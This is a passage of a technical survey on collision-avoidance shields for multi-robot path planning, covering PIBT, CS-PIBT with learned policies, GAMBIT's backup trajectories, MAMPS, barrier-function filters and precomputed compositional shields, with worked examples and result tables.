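PIBT never leaves an agent without a cell, because an agent can reserve an occupied cell only by first asking the occupant to move. If the occupant can't move, it keeps its cell and the agent that asked has to try another. If every request in a chain fails, the agent that started the chain can wait where it is, since no other agent has asked for its cell, and in the worst case every agent waits.

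This argument holds however the agents rank their cells, but it requires them to be able to wait, which robots with momentum cannot do. Jain and colleagues' GAMBIT therefore keeps the structure of PIBT but checks the robots' stopping trajectories as well as their next step.

PIBT is also fast. Eight agents with five actions each have 390,625 joint choices, but PIBT runs its procedure only once per agent per timestep and tries at most five cells each time. On an ordinary laptop, it planned complete paths for 1,000 agents on a map of 43,151 cells in at most five seconds.

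Okumura and colleagues also prove liveness, meaning that every agent eventually reaches its goal, for maps where any two neighbouring cells lie on a loop of at least three cells, as they do on an open floor. On such a map, the agent with the highest priority can always move to its first choice of cell, because the agents in its way can shift round the loop. It therefore reaches its goal within a number of timesteps equal to the map's diameter, the longest of all the shortest paths between two cells. Its priority then drops and another agent has the highest, so every agent reaches its goal within the diameter multiplied by the number of agents. For 100 agents on an empty 32 by 32 grid, that is 62 × 100 = 6,200 timesteps, though in practice most arrive far sooner.

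The theorem doesn't guarantee that all agents will be at their goals at the same time, since an agent that has arrived may have to make way for others. This matters little in a warehouse, where robots keep receiving new goals. The theorem also doesn't hold on maps with dead ends. Suppose an agent's goal is the last cell of a dead end and another agent is in that cell. The second agent can't get out unless the first backs away. But the first agent ranks cells by distance to its goal, which puts backing away last, behind staying where it is, so it waits at every timestep.

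### Feeding the policy into PIBT

Veerapaneni and colleagues developed a shield called CS-PIBT, for "collision shield PIBT". It ranks an agent's moves by the learned policy's probabilities instead of by distance and leaves the rest of PIBT unchanged. This allows backing away to rank first. As in GAMBIT, an agent that can't have its first choice tries its second instead of freezing.

CS-PIBT keeps PIBT's safety guarantee, because that holds for any ranking, but it loses the guarantee that agents reach their goals. That guarantee relied on the top-priority agent always choosing a cell closer to its goal, and a bad policy can send that agent in circles. *PRIMAL3* (2026), a paper on another learned planner for grids, likewise warns that collision-free actions do not ensure coordinated progress.

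Veerapaneni and colleagues compared the two shields on a standard test map, a grid of 32 by 32 cells with obstacles in 10% of them. They ran each of 25 sets of starts and goals with five random seeds. The main policy was MAGAT, an existing network trained to imitate expert solutions, in which nearby agents exchange messages. They did not retrain it, so any difference between its results with the two shields comes from the shield. They also trained a much smaller network, without communication, on the test map itself. A run counted as a success only if every agent reached its goal.

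| Agents | MAGAT, naive shield | MAGAT, CS-PIBT | Small network, CS-PIBT | PIBT ranking by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% | 88% | 98% |
| 200 | 0% | 59% | 59% | 83% |
| 300 | – | 0% | 0% | 55% |

The gap at 100 agents is far too large to be chance, although all the results come from a single map. The small network gained even more. Under the naive shield, it never succeeded with 50 agents and handled only about ten well. In replays, the researchers saw two reasons for the improvement. Under the naive shield, clusters broke up slowly because mainly the agents at the edge could move. Agents resting at their goals also blocked others, whereas under CS-PIBT the others could push past them. The shield added only about 3 milliseconds of computing time per timestep for 200 agents, even in a slow programming language.

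The last column shows that plain PIBT, with no neural network, did better than either network at 200 and 300 agents. Combining the networks with a search algorithm raised their success rates further, but the study concluded that learned policies will struggle to beat classical methods on such maps.

But PIBT's advantage depends on knowing the exact length of the shortest path from every cell to every goal. When the researchers gave it distances that ignored obstacles, it failed in every run with 50 agents. It also failed when they reduced each exact distance by a random amount of up to 10%. MAGAT doesn't use these distances, so the errors didn't affect it. Exact distances are easy to compute on a grid, but Veerapaneni and colleagues expect them to be impractical to compute for realistic robots, whose state also includes heading and speed. They see more promise in learned policies for such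 robots.

### Why a random order works better

PIBT needs an ordered list of actions, but a policy outputs probabilities. Suppose an agent's probabilities are 50% for left, 30% for up, 10% for waiting, 6% for right and 4% for down. The obvious method is to sort the actions from most to least likely, which gives the same list every time. The alternative is to draw the actions at random, one at a time. Left then comes first half the time. When it does, the other four probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, so up has a 60% chance of coming second. The rest of the list is drawn the same way.

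The random order did better in the 2024 study, and its advantage grew with the number of agents. Veerapaneni and colleagues first suspected that the fixed order exaggerated small biases in the network. If the network slightly preferred up to down, for example, a fixed order would try up first every time instead of slightly more often. But the two methods produced lists with very similar distributions, which counts against this explanation.

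Replays suggested livelock instead. Pairs of agents often moved back and forth between the same few cells near an obstacle. Under a fixed order, if the agents return to an earlier arrangement with the same order of priorities, the policy produces the same lists, PIBT makes the same assignment, and the loop repeats. Random lists give the agents a new chance to escape on each pass. If that chance is 10%, only about one loop in 200 lasts 50 passes. The randomness does not reduce safety, since PIBT avoids collisions whatever the order.

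Later work by Vyaltsev and colleagues fits this explanation. They added a rule to CS-PIBT that detects when the agents are about to return to an earlier arrangement and temporarily forbids one of the actions responsible, so that CS-PIBT must produce a different assignment. With this rule, their own policy used the fixed order in their main comparison and solved 1,598 of 1,600 tasks, more than any other method they tested. The rule requires the positions of all agents, so it needs a central computer.

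### A standard tool by 2026

By 2026, CS-PIBT had become a routine part of learned path finding on grids. Vyaltsev and colleagues call it "an established collision-shielding technique" and used it in simulations with more than a million agents. Suzuki and Okumura (2026), in *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, used it during training and in all their main tests.

Suzuki and Okumura also provide broader evidence than the 2024 study. They ran ten policies with and without CS-PIBT on the same 2,800 problems, across six types of map. All ten did better with CS-PIBT, by 9 to 43 percentage points. The policy that was best without it gained the least but still rose from 85.6% to 94.9%, so a better policy reduces the need for a good shield without removing it.

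The shield can also hide differences between policies. Without CS-PIBT, the policies HMAGAT and MAPF-GPT-DDG solved 37.4% and 55.0% of the problems, respectively. With it, they solved 80.1% and 80.2%. A success rate measured under CS-PIBT therefore reflects the shield as well as the network. For this reason, Vyaltsev and colleagues ran separate tests without any shield.

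## Robots with momentum: backup trajectories in place of waiting

On a grid, PIBT can always fall back on waiting. A moving robot can't, so it needs a substitute.

### What breaks when robots cannot wait

Even turning on the spot causes trouble for PIBT. On an ordinary grid, an agent assigned to leave its cell is gone one timestep later, so PIBT can immediately give the cell to another agent. But many warehouse robots can only drive in the direction they face. A robot that faces north and has to leave eastwards spends a timestep turning and still occupies its cell afterwards. Tao, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints*, separate the cell a robot has requested from the action it takes next. PIBT still decides which robot gets which cell, and a second routine then converts each request into a turn, a move or a wait. Their planner solved problems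 with up to 1,000 agents within seconds.

*Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (Yukhnevich and Andreychuk, 2025) instead lets each robot reserve a sequence of up to five turns, moves and waits. A robot can reach 35 cells with five actions, compared with only two, its own and the one in front of it, with a single action. The planner runs again at every timestep, so a robot executes only the first action of its sequence. If the planner finds no new sequence at the next timestep, the robot continues with the rest of the old one and adds a wait at the end, which is already close to following a backup trajectory.

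In both of these models, a robot can stop instantly at any time. A robot with momentum can't, so a planner that looks only one timestep ahead may detect a head-on collision too late for any combination of primitives to prevent it.

Before GAMBIT, Moldagalieva and colleagues adapted PIBT to motion primitives. Their procedure, db-PIBT, chooses the robots' next motions inside their planner, db-LaCAM. The robot furthest from its goal chooses first. Each robot's primitive must not collide with any that other robots have already reserved. If it would collide with any motion available to a robot that has not chosen yet, db-PIBT immediately runs the procedure for that robot, as PIBT does on a grid. But if a robot runs out of primitives, the procedure reports failure and leaves that robot without an action.

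db-LaCAM can cope with such failures because it plans the whole journey before the robots set off. When db-PIBT finds no assignment, the search goes back and tries another combination of motions. Robots that are already moving can't go back. Jain and colleagues point out that db-PIBT prevents collisions but does not always find an assignment, and that this matters most in dense crowds.

### How GAMBIT assigns actions

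Jain and colleagues use the backup trajectory as the missing counterpart of waiting. At each timestep, their shield receives the state of every robot and the first command of every robot's backup, and it returns one command per robot. For each robot, it discards the primitives whose stopping trajectories hit an obstacle, just as it would if the robot were alone. It then goes through the robots in turn and runs the following procedure for each one, say X, that does not yet have an action:

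1. Put X's remaining primitives in random order, drawn so that those with a high probability under the policy tend to come early.
2. Take the next primitive and compute the stopping trajectory that follows from it. Skip the primitive if this trajectory collides with that of any robot that already has an action.
3. Reserve the primitive for X.
4. Look for a robot without an action whose backup trajectory collides with a stopping trajectory that the shield has already reserved. If there is one, say Y, run the whole procedure for Y at once. Repeat this step until no such robot is left or one of them reports failure.
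5. If none has reported failure, X keeps its primitive and reports success. Otherwise, go back to step 2.
6. If the list runs out, X takes the next command of its backup and reports failure.

Every robot then executes its command and stores the rest of its new stopping trajectory, or of its old backup, for the next timestep.

Step 4 is PIBT's priority inheritance, and step 5 is its backtracking. The main change is that two robots conflict if they would collide at any time before both have come to rest, not only in the next timestep. The shield treats a robot that has not chosen yet as if it were about to brake, so it compares a candidate with only one trajectory for each undecided neighbour. db-PIBT has to consider every motion the neighbour might make.

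### Two robots head-on

Suppose two robots of radius 25 centimetres, A and B, drive straight at each other at 1 metre per second, with their centres 1.2 metres apart. Each can speed up or slow down at no more than 2 metres per second squared. Each robot's backup is to brake at once, which brings it to a stop in 25 centimetres. If both follow their backups, their centres end up 70 centimetres apart, which meets the shield's requirement of more than 50.

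Suppose the shield deals with A first, and A's first choice is to accelerate. A would travel 47 centimetres before stopping. Together with B's 25 centimetres, that would leave 48 centimetres between their centres, so B's backup is in the way and the shield runs the procedure for B. B can't make room, because braking straight is its shortest stop. Swerving doesn't help, since one timestep of acceleration moves B only a few centimetres sideways, and B then travels further forwards before it stops. B therefore falls back on its backup and reports failure, and the shield rejects A's acceleration.

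If A coasts next, it needs 35 centimetres to stop and the two robots end up 60 centimetres apart, so the shield accepts the action. The table shows the distance between the robots' centres after both have stopped, for each combination of straight-line actions.

| | B brakes | B coasts | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accelerates | 0.48 m | 0.38 m | 0.26 m |
| A coasts | 0.60 m | 0.50 m | 0.38 m |
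| A brakes | 0.70 m | 0.60 m | 0.48 m |

If A had chosen to coast at first, the shield would not have had to call B, and B would have chosen on its own turn. B could then have braked, straight or diagonally, but it couldn't have coasted, since a distance of exactly 50 centimetres counts as a collision. After A's failed attempt to accelerate, B has no choice, because a robot that reports failure keeps its backup for that timestep. B would therefore brake even if A then braked and left room for B to coast.

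A tenth of a second after A coasts and B brakes, their centres are 1.01 metres apart. A is still moving at 1 metre per second and B at 0.8. If A coasted again, the robots would end up exactly 50 centimetres apart, so the shield now rejects coasting too. A can brake straight, or brake diagonally and begin to pass B on one side. A shield that checked only one timestep ahead would have let both robots accelerate twice, and after that nothing could have prevented a collision.

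If A accelerates, it comes to rest after seven timesteps, while B brakes to rest in five. B is then stationary but still in A's way, so the shield must keep comparing the two until A has also stopped.

Okumura, Tamura and Défago (2019) had already met this problem on grids with *winPIBT*, a version of PIBT in which agents plan several timesteps ahead and their paths can end at different times. They call a set of paths *disentangled* if no two agents collide while both are following their paths, and no agent later crosses the cell where another agent's path has ended. Every agent can then stay in its last cell for as long as necessary. A set of stopping trajectories that passes GAMBIT's check has the same property, with parked robots in place of agents in their last cells.

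### The two safety theorems

A set of trajectories is *jointly collision-free* if all the robots can follow them at the same time without colliding. Jain and colleagues' first theorem states that if the backups are jointly collision-free at the start of a timestep, the procedure finds an action for every robot in finite time, and the resulting stopping trajectories are also jointly collision-free. The theorem therefore covers both safety and feasibility. The paper only sketches the proof, which can be filled in as follows.

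The proof uses a list with one trajectory for each robot. This is the stopping trajectory that follows from the robot's action if it already has one, and the robot's backup otherwise. At the start, every trajectory in the list is a backup, and the backups are jointly collision-free by assumption. The proof has to show that the list is still collision-free each time the shield finishes with a robot X.

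If X's candidate is clear of every trajectory on the list, it replaces X's backup. If it collides with the backup of one undecided robot, Y, then Y has to find a stopping trajectory that is clear of the candidate and of every other stopping trajectory already fixed. Y may displace another robot in the same way. If Y succeeds, all the robots in this chain replace their backups together. If Y fails, it keeps its backup and X gives up the candidate. If X runs out of candidates, it keeps its backup, which was clear of everything on the list before X's turn began. In each case the list stays collision-free. Once every robot has an action, the list consists of the new stopping trajectories.

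The procedure ends because it runs at most once per robot in each timestep and tries at most nine primitives per run. With eight robots, it tries at most 72 primitives per timestep.

According to the second theorem, robots that repeat this procedure at every timestep never collide. The proof applies the single-robot induction to the whole team. All robots start at rest and apart, so staying in place gives them a first set of jointly collision-free backups, and by the first theorem each such set leads to another at the next timestep.

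The guarantee depends on every robot doing what the shield assigns to it. B's backup, for example, is safe only as long as A follows its assignment. Walls don't create this dependence because they don't move.

### When one candidate needs two robots to move

We assumed above that a candidate collides with the backup of at most one undecided robot. This is always true on a grid. In the original PIBT of Okumura and colleagues, a cell holds at most one agent, so a candidate leads to at most one request, and if that request succeeds, the agent that made it gets its cell. In open space, a stop half a metre long can collide with several backups. One robot may then make room and fix its new action before another reports that it can't move. According to Jain and colleagues, each robot fixes its action at most once in a timestep, so the first robot does not return to its backup.

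Suppose robot A is driving at 1 metre per second towards the gap between two parked robots, C and D. Both are 69 centimetres ahead of it, with C 44 centimetres to the left of its line of travel and D 44 centimetres to the right. C has open floor around it, but D is in a corner and can't back away from A. If A accelerates, it will come to rest with its centre 49 centimetres from each of theirs, which is too close. If it coasts or brakes, it will stay clear of both.

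Suppose A's first choice is to accelerate. If the shield calls C before D, the procedure runs like this:

1. C chooses to move 2 centimetres directly away from A's path, which would leave 51 centimetres between them.
2. Before C can report success, the shield looks for undecided robots whose backups collide with any stop it has reserved. D's backup collides with A's stop, so the shield runs the procedure for D.
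3. D has nowhere to go. It keeps its backup, which is to stay put, and reports failure. But it reports this to C's run of the procedure, since that is the one that called it.
4. C therefore gives up its first choice and tries another, moving diagonally away. The shield looks for undecided robots again and finds none, because D now has an action. C reports success.
5. A has received no report of failure and there are no robots left to call, so it keeps its acceleration.

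A's stopping trajectory now overlaps D by almost a centimetre, and the shield has approved both. They will collide unless a later timestep makes an escape possible, so the published procedure does not always provide the guarantee stated in the first theorem. If the shield had called D first, D would have reported its failure directly to A, and A would have had to choose something else.

This mistake disappears if each robot looks only for undecided robots that collide with its own candidate. D's failure then reaches A, which switches to coasting. But the shield has checked C's new action only against the acceleration that A has just given up, not against A's backup. The missing check is usually harmless, because a robot that has made room for a long stop has normally made room for a shorter one. This reasoning can fail, though, when robots move in a ring and the last one takes the space that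 the first was about to leave.

In a hypothetical example, four robots drive clockwise at 1 metre per second around a square loop of corridor so narrow that they can only go straight along each side. Each side is 85 centimetres long, measured along the middle of the corridor, and each robot is 20 centimetres past a corner. Robot E tries to accelerate. F is in the way ahead of it, so F accelerates too, which forces G and then H to do the same. H is directly behind E and has room to accelerate only because E is about to move on.

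A fifth robot, K, is approaching the corner ahead of E from a side corridor. It is already braking as hard as it can and will stop 38 centimetres short of the corner. That is too close for E to accelerate or coast, so when the shield calls K, K reports failure. The shield rejects E's only other primitive, braking, because E would stop 48 centimetres from where H will stop. E has no primitives left, so the shield assigns its backup, which is the same braking manoeuvre, this time without a check.

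None of the failures in Jain and colleagues' tests were collisions, so situations that expose this weakness may be rare, or the program may include a step that the pseudocode leaves out. Either way, the weakness is easy to repair. When a candidate fails, the shield could undo every action it has fixed since reserving that candidate, so that all the robots involved return to their backups. This restores the proof, but the shield may have to run the procedure for the same robot many times in one timestep, which could be slow in a dense crowd.

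Yukhnevich and Andreychuk had already noticed this problem with their sequences of up to five actions, and they avoid it by skipping any sequence that would collide with more than one other robot. The same rule would work in GAMBIT. A robot would then make at most one request at a time, as on a grid, and if that request succeeded, it would need no others. In the examples above, A and E would give up accelerating without making any requests. However, the shield would also reject some moves for which two robots could have made room.

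A third option is to leave the procedure unchanged and check all the new stopping trajectories against one another at the end. If any two collide, the whole team follows its old backups for one more timestep. The old backups are jointly collision-free, so the second theorem holds regardless of how the procedure arrived at its proposal. The check adds little computation because only nearby robots need to be compared.

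### Stop paths for warehouse vehicles

Nagai and Okumura (2026), in *From Gridworlds to Warehouses*, applied a similar idea to automated vehicles that follow a grid but cannot stop at once. A vehicle's speed is the number of cells it will cover in the next timestep, and it can change by at most one per timestep. The vehicle drives only straight ahead and must stop before turning. At speed 3, it covers three cells, then two, then one, so it needs three timesteps and six cells to stop. Nagai and Okumura call this its *stop path* and use it where PIBT would make an agent wait.

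A parked vehicle has the opposite problem, because it can't get out of the way quickly. In the main tests, a quarter turn took two timesteps, so a vehicle that had to make one before leaving its cell could drive out only in the third timestep, and another vehicle could enter the cell only in the fourth. Original PIBT plans a single timestep, so it can't plan this sequence.

The *multi-step* version of PIBT gives each vehicle a choice of action sequences several timesteps long and tries those that end nearest to its goal first. If a sequence crosses the stop path of a vehicle without a plan, that vehicle has to plan next. A vehicle that finds no acceptable sequence gets its stop path. Nagai and Okumura compared the two versions on a 64-by-64 grid with obstacles in a fifth of the cells, using sequences of six timesteps:

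| Vehicles | Original PIBT | Multi-step PIBT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The figures are the share of problems solved. Original PIBT solved none, even with only twenty vehicles on more than 3,000 free cells. The comparison does not show how much the stop path contributed, because the new version also plans further ahead, which alone would help a parked vehicle turn and leave.

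Vehicles execute only the first action of each sequence and then plan again, as robots do in GAMBIT. Nagai and Okumura also combined their version of PIBT with LaCAM, a search algorithm that tries other joint moves when PIBT gets stuck. With 50 to 200 vehicles on the same map, the combination solved every problem if the vehicles planned again after each timestep, and none if they completed all six actions first. Nagai and Okumura suspect that completing the whole sequence leads vehicles into dead ends, since a moving vehicle can't simply go back to where it was.

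The stop path is less safe than GAMBIT's backup. GAMBIT certifies an action together with the braking that follows it, so the rest of the certified path always brings the robot to a complete stop. A vehicle's six-timestep sequence can end while it is still moving. After the first action, the planner also replaces the rest of that sequence with a new stop path from the vehicle's current state, which isn't yet known to be clear of the other vehicles' stop paths. GAMBIT's induction therefore doesn't carry over. This is less serious for LaCAM because it plans everything in advance and can discard a bad plan before any vehicle moves.

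Nagai and Okumura also forbid *follower collisions*, in which a vehicle enters a cell in the same timestep that another leaves it. The rule guards against the vehicle in front breaking down instead of moving. It also rules out the way PIBT cleared the corridor, with each agent moving into the cell that the agent ahead was leaving.

When Nagai and Okumura repeated some of their tests without the rule, the success rate was lower, even though the vehicles had more options. They guess that the rule prevents vehicles from bunching up in tight queues, where they later block one another permanently.

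## Choosing which robots brake

When a team's proposed actions are unsafe together, GAMBIT looks for a safe primitive for each robot in turn. A much cruder rule treats the whole team as one large robot and applies model predictive shielding to it. If taking the proposed actions for one timestep and then braking would cause any robot to collide, all the robots brake at once.

This rule is safe for the same reason as the single-robot shield, but one robot that gets too close to a pillar makes all the others brake. If each robot independently gets this close to an obstacle in 1% of timesteps, a team of eight brakes in about 8% of them, and a team of a hundred in 63%.

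### Switching robots one by one

Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, let each robot either follow the policy or brake. For 20 robots that already gives more than a million combinations, so their shield doesn't try them all. It works as follows:

1. Assume that every robot takes the action its policy proposed.
2. Simulate that timestep, followed by braking for the whole team. List the robots that collide before they have come to rest.
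3. If the list is empty, execute the actions.
4. Otherwise, switch the listed robots to braking and return to step 2.
5. If all the listed robots were already braking, make the whole team brake.

The shield has to repeat the simulation because one robot's braking can endanger another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three robots. The middle robot is about to hit an obstacle, and braking prevents that but causes the robot on its right to run into it. This collision appears in the second simulation, so the shield makes the right-hand robot brake as well. The third simulation has no collisions, so the left-hand robot can carry on.

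Step 5 covers cases in which the list contains the wrong robot. A robot counts as safe once it has stopped without a collision, even if another robot hits it later. Suppose robot A moves slowly into the path of a faster robot C and stops there, and C can't stop in time even if it brakes at once. The list then contains C each time and never A, although braking A alone would prevent the collision. The shield therefore falls back to braking the whole team.

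The safety proof applies the single-robot induction to the whole team, with every robot braking as the backup. The procedure ends because every pass switches at least one more robot to braking or triggers step 5. A team of N robots therefore needs at most N + 1 simulations.

Zhang and colleagues tested the shield over 500 episodes with three or four robots and three or four obstacles. They had trained the policy with a collision penalty, but without the shield, it kept a robot safe for a whole episode less than half the time when there were four robots and four obstacles. Under both MAMPS and the crude rule, every robot stayed safe in every episode. In many of the tests, robots reached their goals about ten times as often under MAMPS as under the crude rule. With three robots, the success rate under MAMPS was close to that of the unshielded policy, which counted robots as successful even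 if they had collided. With four, the success rate under MAMPS fell sharply, probably because the robots met more often and so had to brake more.

A sharp drop from three robots to four suggests that larger teams may do even worse. MAMPS never considers a robot's second-choice action, so a robot that could have swerved has to brake. MAMPS also needs a central computer with access to every robot's state and proposed action.

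### Why pairwise constraints can conflict

A filter based on control barrier functions can change commands by smaller amounts. It usually has one constraint for each pair of robots, or 28 for a team of eight, and these constraints can conflict even if each pair could satisfy its constraint on its own.

Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues (2019), in *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications*, give an example with three aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. Aircraft 1 is flying towards the gap between aircraft 2 and 3, which are coming towards it side by side. The constraint for aircraft 1 and 2 assumes that both will escape by turning right, and the one for aircraft 1 and 3 assumes that both will turn left. Let ω be an aircraft's turn rate, from −1 (hard right) to +1 (hard left). At minimum speed, the two constraints are

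ω₁ + ω₂ ≤ −2

ω₁ + ω₃ ≥ 2

The first requires aircraft 1 to turn hard right and the second requires it to turn hard left, so it can satisfy either one but not both.

Squires and colleagues solve this by assigning each aircraft a single evading manoeuvre and basing all its constraints on that manoeuvre. If every aircraft then performs its own manoeuvre, all the constraints hold, so the filter always has at least one solution. However, more positions count as unsafe. In the example, if all three aircraft turned left, aircraft 1 and 2 would pass within 0.06 units of each other, which is less than the minimum of 0.5. The filter would therefore have to keep the aircraft from reaching the position in the example.

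Robots that can brake have the same problem if their acceleration is limited. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure how much room the constraints leave:

γ = max over u of [ min over ℓ of (cℓ·u − βℓ) ]

Here u is an acceleration the robot can produce, and constraint ℓ requires cℓ·u to be at least βℓ. If γ is negative, no such acceleration satisfies every constraint.

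This room can disappear quickly. In one simulation, a drone was flying away from two radio stations and had to stay within 500 metres of both. Under an ordinary barrier filter, γ fell from 12.0 to −0.19 metres per second squared in one half-second control period, even though each constraint on its own could still have been met with at least 0.15 to spare. In a harder task, four drones had to stretch a chain of radio links almost to its limit, and in all 20 runs the ordinary filter reached a point where no command met every constraint.

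Yang and He's own controller completed all 20. It tests nine commands, from the ordinary filter's choice to the one that leaves the most room, and predicts γ one control period ahead so that it acts earlier. It doesn't guarantee that a command will exist in later periods.

Another option is to let the robots break the constraints slightly. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) proves a limit on how far its filter can let them break the constraints, and enlarges the safety margin to compensate. Because the robots' braking is limited, some violation remains possible however heavily the filter penalises it. A "yielding matrix" sets how the robots give way to one another, without a fixed order of priority.

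### One blend for a group of unlike robots

In *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine a barrier filter with backup trajectories for teams whose robots move and brake differently. For example, a car has to keep its steering within limits that depend on its speed, while a robot with two independently driven wheels can turn on the spot. Each type of robot has its own braking policy.

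At each control update, the filter goes through these steps:

1. Compute two commands for each robot: the one it would like to execute, which comes from an ordinary barrier filter, and the one that begins its braking manoeuvre.
2. Link any two robots whose safety circles are less than 3 metres apart. Robots that are linked directly or through others form a group.
3. For each group, blend the two commands using the formula below, with the same λ for every robot in the group. Start at λ = 1, which is the desired command, and work down to λ = 0, which is full braking.
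4. For each λ, simulate one timestep and then let each linked pair brake to rest. Use the first λ for which every robot can execute its command and every pair stays safe.

u = u_brake + λ·(u_desired − u_brake)

To stay safe, a pair of robots must meet two conditions throughout the braking manoeuvre. Let d be the distance between them, R the minimum allowed distance, and h = d² − R². The first condition is h ≥ 0, which means the robots stay at least R apart. The second limits how fast they approach each other. With the settings used in the tests, it is ḣ + 2h ≥ 0, where ḣ is the rate of change of h.

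The second condition is much stricter. The two robots in the head-on example, each driving at 1 metre per second, can stop in time from 1 metre apart, but the second condition fails when they are closer than about 2.1 metres. The safety proof doesn't need the second condition, but it provides an earlier warning. When Kim and colleagues let robots drive without the filter, a check using both conditions usually failed 0.85 seconds before the robots got too close, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 seconds for the first condition alone.

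The main theorem establishes *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if the filter has a valid choice now, it will have one at every later update. This holds because λ = 0 is always a valid choice. Each pair has already passed a simulation in which both robots brake, and if the whole group brakes, every pair continues along its simulated path. As in Squires and colleagues' solution, each robot has one manoeuvre that satisfies all its pairwise conditions. Recursive feasibility does not depend on the success of the barrier filter that proposes the desired commands.

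The theorem assumes that robots also meet both conditions when they first come within range of each other. This looks easy to achieve at the tested speeds, which never exceeded 1 metre per second. The guarantee covers only the moments when the filter updates the commands.

All the robots in a group share one λ because braking harder isn't always safer for the others. Suppose robot A follows robot B, both at 1 metre per second, with their centres 55 centimetres apart. If both brake immediately, or both coast for a 0.1-second timestep and then brake, they stay 55 centimetres apart. But if A coasts for that timestep while B brakes for a third robot ahead, A ends up 45 centimetres from B, which is a collision.

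Kim and colleagues also tested a version in which each robot chose its own λ, assuming its neighbours would choose the same. With 30 robots, pairs of separately approved commands failed the joint check in 26 of 50 trials, not counting cases in which a robot was braking fully. This never happened with a shared λ, but the robots then braked fully in 8.6% of the timesteps in which they were near others, compared with 0.7% when they chose separately.

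In the main simulations, 10, 20 or 30 robots of five types crossed an area 11 metres square without obstacles. The researchers ran 50 trials for each team size.

| Method | Safe arrivals, 10 robots | Safe arrivals, 20 robots | Safe arrivals, 30 robots | Trials with a violation, 30 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' filter | 98.0% | 92.0% | 85.6% | 0% |
| Same filter, one braking model for all robots | 96.8% | 88.8% | 74.9% | 28% |
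| Barrier filter alone | 97.6% | 88.4% | 79.5% | 86% |
| Backup barrier functions | 97.6% | 83.2% | 58.1% | 84% |
| Barrier filter assuming worst-case neighbours | 54.8% | 19.4% | 5.1% | 100% |

A robot arrives safely if it reaches its goal without violating the minimum distance. This distance includes some extra room, so not every violation is a physical collision. Counting all arrivals, safe or not, the barrier filter alone brought 90.2% of the 30 robots to their goals, 4.6 percentage points more than the full filter did.

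The second row shows why the filter must account for how each robot brakes. When the researchers compared the models in the same situations with 30 robots, the common braking model approved a blend that the specific models rejected in 11.25% of decisions. The opposite happened in only 0.48%, so nearly all the common model's errors were unsafe approvals.

The researchers also drove five small robots, each configured as a different type, through a shared crossing at up to 0.3 metres per second. All five reached their goals without a collision when they used the filter, but there was a collision when they used the barrier filter alone. This shows that the method can run on real robots, but a demonstration with five slow robots gives little evidence of how reliable it is.

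The shared λ will probably cause problems in larger crowds. With 30 robots in 121 square metres, each has about 4 square metres, so links of 3 metres or more can join most of the team into one group. One near miss then slows robots on the other side of the floor, much as under the crude rule, though they may only have to brake partially.

### Shields computed in advance

All the methods described so far need an engineer to provide a backup manoeuvre or a barrier function. A shield like the one Alshiekh and colleagues introduced can be computed from just a temporal logic rule and a model of the environment.

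Such rules can cover much more than collisions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a version of temporal logic that combines statements about the current state with operators such as "and", "or", "next", "always" and "until". In one example, doors stay open only while teammates stand on pressure plates, and an agent passing through them must always have a way back until it reaches its goal. Another rule forbids an unloaded warehouse robot from staying in the way of one that is delivering a requested shelf. The logic can't require that something eventually happens, so it can't express that every robot must arrive.

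For some rules, braking isn't a valid backup. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) consider a line of cars in which each must stay less than 200 metres behind the car ahead without hitting it. A car that stops will break this rule if the car ahead keeps driving.

The algorithm that computes such a shield needs a finite number of states because it works by elimination. It starts with all the states that don't break the rule and repeatedly deletes any from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining state, until nothing changes. Positions and velocities are continuous, so an engineer first has to divide them into cells. With just 20 cells for each of a robot's two position and two velocity variables, one robot has 160,000 states, two have about 26 billion, and eight have about 4 × 10⁴¹.

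Brorholt and colleagues reached this limit with three cars, one of them outside the shield's control. After 12 hours, the computation of a central shield was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, it finished in 78 minutes. Computing separate shields for the individual cars took 3 seconds.

Each of these local shields uses only the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. At first, no such shield existed for most of the cars, because a car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and after a crash it can't keep its own distance. Shields became possible once each car could assume that the one behind would not hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The cars then don't need to communicate on the road, but an engineer has to find suitable guarantees and order them so that no shield relies, even indirectly,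 on its own guarantee.

Local shields can also forbid too much. Suppose two robots stand at a doorway, each can go or wait, and the only unsafe outcome is that both go. If each robot's shield must prevent a collision whatever the other does, both have to wait forever. Adalat and colleagues solve this with a *contract*, a set of promises, one for each robot. If robot 2 promises to wait, robot 1 may go.

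The algorithm certifies all the promises in a contract together, so robots can rely on one another's promises without a fixed order. In the largest problems, it examined up to 12,001 candidate contracts and certified up to 390. In three of the six test environments, no set of ordinary local shields could enforce the chosen rule. A team can switch to another certified contract only between runs, so it can't change which robots give way in the middle of a conflict.

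Yang and Yoshida instead give local shields a memory. In one of their examples, two agents that can't see each other still pass safely because each shield tracks the timestep and allows only the moves in an agreed sequence. Memory doesn't fully make up for a limited viewing range, though. When the researchers repeated their four-by-four grid test with three agents, the permissive shield ran out of certified actions in 41% of runs if the agents could see one cell around them, and in 2% if they could see two.

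The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Whose actions change | Main cost | Who must coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rule | Every robot brakes | One robot in danger stops the team | The whole team, through a central computer |
| MAMPS | Robots in danger brake, and the whole team if that fails | Up to N + 1 simulations per timestep, and no second choices | The whole team, through a central computer |
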